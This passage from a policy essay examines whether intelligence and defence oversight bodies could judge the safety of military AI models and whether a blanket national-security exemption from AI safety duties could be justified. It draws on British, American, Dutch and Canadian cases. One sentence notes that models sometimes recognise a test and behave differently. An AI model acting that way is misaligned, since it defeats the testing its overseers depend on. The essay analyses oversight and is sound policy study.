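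On 27 January 2025 President Trump dismissed the three Democratic members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board. That left one member, Beth Williams, two short of the quorum the board needs to open new reviews or adopt reports, although its staff could continue some existing work. Two of the dismissed members sued. A district judge ruled in May 2025 that their removal was unlawful, but the appeals court put that ruling on hold in July. The president nominates new members and the Senate confirms them, so the board's future depends heavily on the president, whose agencies it reviews.

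The EU's General Court upheld the American safeguards in *Latombe* without considering these dismissals.

Governments can weaken an overseer less openly by limiting its money and staff. In Britain, the Home Secretary is legally required to fund the Commissioner and signs many of the warrants that the Commissioner's judges review. For 2025/26 the Commissioner's office, IPCO, received £15.31 million, about 4 percent less than the year before. Requests for communications data had grown by 31.5 percent since 2020, and the office had taken on eight more responsibilities without additional funding. IPCO warned that more cuts would probably mean fewer or shallower inspections, or slower approvals.

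Agencies can also influence whom the overseer employs, because staff need security clearance. The Commissioner's office tried to hire Eric Kind, a surveillance law expert, as head of investigations. The Home Office refused him clearance after MI5 objected to his work with privacy groups. A court found the refusal unfair, but the office had already abandoned the appointment, according to Computer Weekly.

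Ministers can also block access. In 2023 the Foreign Secretary refused to give the Commissioner certain documents, the first time any public authority had done so. Leveson challenged the refusal and obtained the documents in September 2024.

### What they have done about AI

Britain's Investigatory Powers Commissioner has publicly gone furthest in overseeing AI. In March 2025 his office defined which uses of AI it will examine, including software that helps officials apply for warrants, analyses intercepted data, or selects data for deletion. The definition covers both purpose-built tools and ordinary commercial software with AI features, and inspectors now use it when they visit agencies. The office's main concerns are whether AI lets agencies investigate more people and whether it changes how far they intrude on privacy (IPCO (2025)).

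Most of the technical knowledge comes from the Technology Advisory Panel, whose six members include three academics and three people with careers in defence or intelligence. They have taken part in AI workshops at GCHQ and designed a training programme for the judges. The panel's *AI Proportionality Assessment Aid* (2025) contains questions for each stage of a model's life. At the start, officials should explain why simpler rules would not work. During training, they should justify the volume of data and ask whether it could be smaller. If an outside supplier trained the model, they should ask what assurances it has given. Once the model is running, they should consider whether it produces results faster than people can check them. The panel describes these questions as prompts for judgement, not as the legal test of proportionality.

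The aid would make it much easier for an inspector to challenge an agency that claims it needs AI. But the panel's advice is not binding, and its members are each contracted for only 20 days a year, or 120 days in total. The panel has a legal power to demand documents but has never used it. Its chair, the computer scientist Muffy Calder, told Computer Weekly that it works through trust. Caroline Wilson Palow of the campaign group Privacy International replied that overseers "must verify, not trust alone". Her group won a case against MI5 over unlawfully held data, a problem MI5 had known about for years before telling its overseers.

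Computer Weekly also reported that Leveson did not consult the panel before he approved a secret order against Apple in January 2025. If that is right, he made one of the most technical decisions in his remit without his own technical advisers. Apple responded to the order by withdrawing its strongest encryption option for cloud storage in Britain.

Other oversight bodies have done less, or have made less of their work public. The CTIVD reviewed the Dutch services' automated tools for searching public sources and reported in 2022 that the law offered too little protection, given how much personal data the tools could access. NSIRA announced a review of how Canada's security agencies use and govern AI. The American board held a public forum on AI in national security in July 2024, six months before it lost its quorum.

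### Could they judge whether a model is safe?

Suppose GCHQ runs a frontier model over intercepted messages. A visiting inspector from the Commissioner's office would have access to the files and could use her legal powers to ask which warrants produced the messages, how often the model flags the wrong person, and who reads its output.

The Commissioner oversees powers such as interception and hacking, and has no mandate to ask whether thieves who copied a model held by GCHQ could use it to help shut down a hospital's computers. Answering that question would also require specialists who could try to make the model attack a test network, enough computing power to run it many times, and someone able to check how well GCHQ protects its copy. The panel's aid asks how an agency protects its data from loss, but it does not mention testing for dangerous abilities. Britain's AI Security Institute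 has people who know how to run such tests, but the government set it up as a research body, without powers to inspect an intelligence service.

The other bodies are no better placed to limit national security exemptions in AI regulation. The American and German judges rule on surveillance requests, and the two Dutch bodies oversee intelligence work under a statute on investigative powers. Canada's NSIRA has the widest remit and could probably examine how the armed forces govern an AI model used for intelligence, but it could only make recommendations.

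One task of Britain's surveillance watchdog comes close to a safety judgement. When GCHQ discovers a flaw in widely used software, it must choose, like the German police, between having the flaw repaired and keeping it for hacking. Since 2022 the Commissioner has overseen how GCHQ weighs the advantage of keeping a flaw secret against the danger to everyone else, and members of the panel have attended the inspections. AI models that find flaws quickly will make this work more important. Parliament could extend the same kind of review to the models themselves, but the Commissioner would need many more technical staff.

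Ashley Deeks, a University of Virginia law professor and former White House lawyer, argues in *The Double Black Box* (2025) that AI may be harder to oversee than other secret programmes. Secrecy already hides national security decisions from the public, which she calls one black box. Many AI systems form a second box inside it, because even the officials who use them cannot fully explain their results. A legislator or judge who gets past the secrecy may therefore find nobody who can explain a decision. She thinks this threatens public law values such as legality, competence and accountability. Because traditional overseers were struggling before AI, she also looks for pressure from others, such as technology companies and allied governments, and wants Congress to legislate on the riskiest uses.

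Her hope for companies now looks weaker in the United States, given what happened to Anthropic and the contract rules in NSPM-11.

Deeks is right that official secrecy and the opacity of AI models make each other worse, but secrecy is harder to overcome. The MI5 affair involved no AI, and ordinary secrecy was enough to defeat every check. An inspector can test an opaque model without understanding how it works, by giving it a thousand cases with known answers and counting the mistakes. Models sometimes recognise a test and behave differently, and a list of known cases will miss dangers that nobody has thought of. But an inspector who could run the model herself would not have to depend entirely on the ministry's description of it, as the Commissioner depended on MI5's description of its dealings with De Simone.

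## Could a blanket exemption for military AI pass a necessity test?

No court has decided whether a state needs its AI exemption, but a judge may one day have to, and legislators can raise the question whenever they draft or amend a safety law. Either would have to compare the exemption with narrower ones. A blanket exemption removes every safety duty from every military system, so the government would have to show that keeping any of those duties, in any form, would harm security.

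In the earlier example, a company adapts its public model for a defence ministry. The ministry's version has had classified training and no longer refuses to help with cyberattacks. Suppose that 200 specialists use it on a closed network. A full safety regime would require the company to assess the model's risks, let outsiders test it, report serious incidents, protect the model's files from theft and publish a summary of its safety work. It would also let a regulator halt the model's use. The EU's AI Act imposes some version of most of these duties for public models.

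### Six duties for one classified model

| Duty | Security reason for an exemption | Less restrictive alternative | What the ministry could still justify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | The document would list what the model can attack and where it fails | A classified filing that covers only the changes from the public version | Keeping the filing from the ordinary regulator |
| Outside testing | Testers would see secret data and methods | Cleared testers who work on the ministry's own computers | Refusing testers without clearance |
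| Incident reporting | A report could expose an operation or an unrepaired weakness | A prompt report to a cleared body, and a later one without operational details | Withholding those details |
| Protection of the model's files | An inspector would learn how a secret network works | The same duty, with cleared inspectors | Nothing, apart from the choice of inspector |
| Public summary | Enemies would learn what the model can do | Delayed publication, and a yearly count of exempt systems | Withholding most of the content, perhaps for years |
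| Power to halt | An outsider could switch off a system during an operation | A halt order from a military safety regulator, which a minister can suspend in writing for a limited time | Refusing a civilian regulator this power during operations |

The reasons in the first five rows all concern secrecy, which a law can protect by changing who receives the information. The power to halt raises a different problem because it gives someone outside the chain of command control over an operation.

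An exemption from the duty to protect model files is the hardest to justify, because it would cover the version that is more dangerous if stolen. A thief would have to remove the public model's safeguards before using it to attack a hospital, but could use the ministry's version immediately.

Testers with security clearance already exist, but they work for the government that uses the models or for the companies that sell them, so they are not independent. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* describes agreements under which Anthropic and OpenAI gave the American standards agency NIST access to major new models before and after release. For secret systems, the White House wants the testing methods it ordered in NSPM-11 "at appropriate classification levels", and it told officials to plan a test range for national security AI. Small Wars Journal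 reports that cleared specialists already evaluate commercial models under an NSA arrangement.

Incident reports matter outside the defence ministry because the public version of a model may have the same fault as the classified one, and only the company can fix it.

### How Britain fills its own exemptions

Armed forces have for decades handled dangerous technology that civilian safety law does not fully cover. Under the UK Ministry of Defence's safety policy, *JSP 815 Element 3* (2026), most British safety law applies to the armed forces. Where it does not, the ministry must make arrangements whose results are, as far as reasonably practicable, "at least as good as those required by UK legislation". If a law excludes defence and the ministry has no rule of its own, staff must follow the intent of the law as if it applied to them.

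Eight defence regulators enforce these arrangements, covering the environment, fire, land systems, shipping, medicine, nuclear safety, explosives and aviation. The arrangements also apply to suppliers. The UK Ministry of Defence's *SMP10. Safety Requirements and Contracts* says contractors should provide safety data in a form officials can audit, and give the ministry's safety authorities access.

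Where a statute lets the Defence Secretary grant exemptions, staff must apply for a certificate. The UK Ministry of Defence's *JSP 815 Annex B* (2026) calls exemption a last resort, for when national security requires it or compliance would directly compromise operational capability. A defence regulator reviews the application first. If the application fails, the activity must stop until it complies or a new application succeeds. Certificates normally last five years at most, carry conditions, and can be revoked at any time.

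This is close to a necessity test and stricter than the waivers under NSM-25, which an agency's own AI officer could grant. But the Defence Secretary still decides whether his own department needs an exemption, and consulting the civilian regulator is only best practice in some cases. Nobody can prosecute the ministry itself under the main health and safety statute, but the civilian Health and Safety Executive can issue notices and a formal censure, and can prosecute individual officials.

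Private suppliers have no such immunity. In 2011 a Red Arrows pilot, Sean Cunningham, died when his ejection seat fired on the ground and its parachute failed to open. The Health and Safety Executive prosecuted the manufacturer, Martin-Baker, which had not warned the Royal Air Force that overtightening a bolt could jam the mechanism. A court fined the company £1.1 million in 2018. A civilian regulator enforced a safety duty against a maker of military equipment without controlling how the air force used its jets.

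None of Britain's eight defence regulators is dedicated to AI, but the country has a separate military AI policy, JSP 936, which requires "appropriate human oversight", according to The Cove, an Australian Army website. The defence regulators could make rules for AI because the policy lets them fill gaps in the law.

### The Nimrod crash

In September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in the air, probably because leaking fuel had reached a hot pipe. All 14 people on board died.

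The Nimrod had a safety case, a document meant to show that its operators had found and controlled the dangers. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, reported in 2009 that the document was full of errors and that a properly prepared one could have prevented the disaster. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had written it and left more than 40 percent of the hazards "open". The defence contractor QinetiQ had acted as independent adviser, and ministry officials had accepted the result. Most of those involved assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades.

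The ministry created the Military Aviation Authority in 2010 in response. It writes the air safety rules for all the armed forces, certifies aircraft, audits units and suppliers, and can withdraw the approvals companies need to work on military aircraft. Its rules make named senior officers personally responsible for the risk to life. Accidents have continued, including a 2018 Red Arrows crash in Wales that killed an engineer, Corporal Jonathan Bayliss. The Defence Safety Authority, which by then included the aviation regulator, investigated the crash and published its findings.

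The Nimrod case suggests that a classified filing is not a sufficient safeguard. The aircraft had a filing, an adviser and an official sign-off, but nobody had tested whether the filing was true. A risk assessment for a secret model could fail in the same way unless an inspector can also run the model.

### Inspectors at American nuclear weapons sites

The US Energy Department builds the country's nuclear weapons and sets its own safety rules. In 1988, Congress created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board as an outside check. According to GAO's *Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (2025), a review by Congress's audit office, the government had put production ahead of safety during the Cold War, and accidents at civilian reactors had then damaged public trust.

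The board is meant to have five expert members. It has about 110 staff and oversees roughly 100 facilities at ten sites. Inspectors based at five of the sites write weekly reports, which the board publishes. The law entitles it to "prompt and unfettered access" to facilities, people and information. It cannot make rules or impose penalties, but it publishes its formal recommendations and the Energy Secretary must answer them in writing.

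The board has found dangers that insiders had accepted. Designers of a plutonium plant in South Carolina had assumed that workers would notice a spill or fire with their own senses and leave before any radiation reached them. The board pointed out that other plutonium plants did not rely on workers to do this. It also found that Los Alamos National Laboratory had not analysed accidents such as a truck carrying radioactive material falling off a cliff. It could publish both findings without revealing how a warhead works.

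The board's weakness is political. It lost its quorum in January 2025, when its chair retired, according to American Nuclear Society's *DNFSB’s Summers ends board tenure, extending agency’s loss of quorum*. By late October one member remained, and GAO (2025) had warned that a board of one could not issue recommendations or hold hearings. Staff kept inspecting, and Arms Control Association's *U.S. Weapons Complex Safety Board at Risk* states that they received authority to demand reports from the department. In April 2026 the remaining member, Patricia Lee, was still sending advice under her own name (Lee (2026), in *FY26 Shutdown Impact and Lessons Learned*).

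The board's access has also shrunk. An earlier Energy Department order had limited its contact with contractors (Defense Daily, *Federal Safety Board Details Fears of Lost Access at Nuclear Weapons Sites*), and the two bodies later signed an agreement on access. In summer 2026 the board's chair told Congress that officials had refused to give it unredacted reports, schedules of highly hazardous work and operational databases (Neugeboren (2026), *Here's why a top safety watchdog can't get full access*). A government could not fairly cite this as proof that such inspections are unworkable as a milder alternative to a blanket exemption, because the obstacle was the department's own refusal to cooperate.

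### The Navy's reactors

Naval Reactors, a joint office of the Navy and the Energy Department, is the strongest example of a military body that regulates itself well. It is responsible for the reactors in American submarines and aircraft carriers. The civilian Nuclear Regulatory Commission does not license these reactors, and the safety board has no authority over them. Admiral Hyman Rickover built the programme in the late 1940s and led it until 1982. Its director now serves for eight years and is responsible for every reactor from design to disposal. The Navy says its nuclear ships have travelled more than 150 million miles without a reactor accident.

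The programme shows that safety does not always need an outside regulator, but its conditions are unusual. Crews live beside the reactors they operate, so they bear the risk themselves, and one serious accident could close foreign ports to the fleet. If thieves stole the ministry's AI model, by contrast, most of the harm would fall on people outside the ministry. Naval Reactors has also had decades to study one kind of machine, whereas a company may replace its AI model within months.

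The programme is also partly open to outside scrutiny. It has asked the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to review new reactor designs and publishes yearly figures on radiation exposure. Its own discipline has failed at times. In 2014 the Navy discovered that dozens of sailors at a training site in South Carolina had cheated on reactor qualification exams.

### Controls on military AI

Some of the milder measures in the table already exist for military AI, but none covers the ministry's model completely.

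Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires its parties to review whether new weapons can be used lawfully in war. The United States has not ratified the Protocol but reviews its weapons as a matter of policy. States need not publish the results. The reviews do not cover whether a thief could copy the software, and a model that writes code may not count as a weapon.

The Pentagon directive *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* goes further for autonomous weapons. Breaking Defense describes two senior reviews, one before formal development and one before use in the field, which the deputy secretary may waive for urgent military need. But the 2023 text, which NSPM-11 ordered the Pentagon to revise, does not apply to "autonomous or semi-autonomous cyberspace capabilities" or to systems that are not weapons. A model that helps specialists attack computer networks could therefore avoid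 both reviews.

Congress uses the annual defence authorisation act to add duties. Section 1061 of the act for fiscal year 2026, which Congress passed in December 2025, requires the Pentagon to tell the defence committees within 30 days when it waives the directive (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026, *The NDAA*). The notice must be unclassified and must give the reason, the weapon and the expected duration, with a classified annex if necessary. This is a working example of the disclosure that a blanket exemption presumes is impossible. Basumallik and colleagues point out that the section does not require a further notice when a waiver outlasts its expected end.

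The same act orders a common assessment framework for the Pentagon's AI models. Officials have until June 2027 to write it and until January 2028 to assess major systems. A system counts as "major" only if it has at least 500 users a year and is not used solely for research and testing. The model with 200 users would not qualify, although its missing refusals make it riskier than many office assistants with thousands of users. Another section requires security standards for AI contractors and directs the Pentagon to weigh the reduction in risk against the delay to development.

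Kraus (2026), in *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling*, adds that intelligence agencies must track the safety and lawfulness of their AI systems and set testing standards according to risk. He doubts that the Pentagon will apply its framework as cautiously as the text suggests, because its own AI strategy accepts more risk.

Drafts of the act for fiscal year 2027 would go further. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) describes a Senate committee text that would require ways for people to intervene in autonomous weapons or shut them down, records of how the weapons select targets, and a repository of failures and near misses. The text would also ban AI from deciding to launch a nuclear weapon. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reports that the Pentagon would have to share details of its safety testing with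 Congress. The House Armed Services Committee's draft includes a programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities.

These are proposals, and they would also need an office able to carry them out. The Senate text relies on the Pentagon's operational testing office, whose budget the administration proposed to cut by two thirds.

### The best case for a blanket exemption

Speed is the Pentagon's main argument. Its AI strategy of January 2026 states that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". The strategy also set up a "Barrier Removal Board" to remove obstacles to adoption. This argument is strong in war. If an enemy changes its drones every few weeks, an army that waits three months for an inspector may lose soldiers because its software is out of date.

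But only duties that come before use cause this delay. An army can report an incident afterwards, and a company can protect its files while soldiers use the model. Even testing before use can build on the company's tests of the public version. Testing also serves the army's interests. Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025) warn in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* that AI can perform much worse in conditions unlike its training data, so a system trained to recognise vehicles in forests may misidentify them in a desert. A law could suspend prior testing during combat and require it once the emergency ends. British courts make a similar distinction in negligence cases, where the state's immunity covers actual or imminent fighting but not failures in planning and preparation.

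Secrecy is a serious argument for the exemption, because an archive of the weaknesses of every military model would attract spies. In 2015 the US government disclosed that hackers had stolen background investigation records on more than 21 million people from its personnel office. People with security clearances can also leak secrets, as Edward Snowden did. A state can reduce the danger by keeping each filing on the ministry's own computers and sending inspectors there, as the nuclear board does. Some risk remains, and the government is entitled to count it. But 200 specialists and the company's engineers already know the model, so three inspectors would add little to that risk.

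The argument that rivals accept no limits is harder to answer. The White House says that competitors use military AI "with little regard for appropriate human oversight", and Simmons-Edler and colleagues observe that governments may resist rules that bind only themselves. If a duty reduces what a weapon can do, a rival without that duty gains an advantage, and a judge would have little evidence to contradict a general who said so. The argument is strongest against giving an outside body the power to halt a system, and weak against a duty to protect the model's files, since rivals are the most likely to steal them.

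Supporters of an exemption can also object that lawmakers wrote AI safety rules for products on sale to the public. That is true of many of the rules for AI systems. Telling people that an AI system helped make a decision about them is sensible for a bank loan but absurd for an air strike. This justifies separate military rules, which is how Britain handles safety law that does not fit, but it does not show that a dangerous model needs no assessment. Simmons-Edler and colleagues find that military certification methods, designed for conventional weapons, do not fit AI well either, so an army that relied on its existing procedures would still need to adapt them.

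### What a government would have to prove

The British application for an exemption certificate is a useful starting point for the evidence. The applicant must name the exact provision, explain why the activity cannot comply, identify who is at risk, and state how far it falls short and for how long. It must also list its attempts to comply and the safeguards it will use instead, with a cost-benefit analysis if cost is the obstacle. A renewal has to report whether the previous safeguards worked. For the ministry's AI model, a similar application could ask for this:

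- To escape the risk assessment, the ministry should show what a cleared reader would learn that its own staff and suppliers do not already know, and why it could not keep that passage in a separate annex.
- Before it refuses outside testers, it should state how long the tests would take, which operation they would delay and how many cleared testers are available. It should also submit its own test results to the reviewer.
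- For incident reporting, it needs a realistic account of how an enemy could obtain and use a report, and of why delaying the details until engineers have repaired the fault would not be enough.
- If it wants relief from a rule on protecting the model's files, it should identify the rule that obstructs its work, name the equivalent protection it uses, and supply the results of attempts by its own security testers to steal a copy.
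- For the public summary, it should justify each omission and set a date for reconsidering it. It should also explain any refusal to publish even the number of exempt systems.
- To refuse an outside power to halt, it should produce records of exercises that show what happens when the model stops suddenly and what soldiers would use in its place. It should also name the officer who can switch the model off, and show that this officer has practised doing so.
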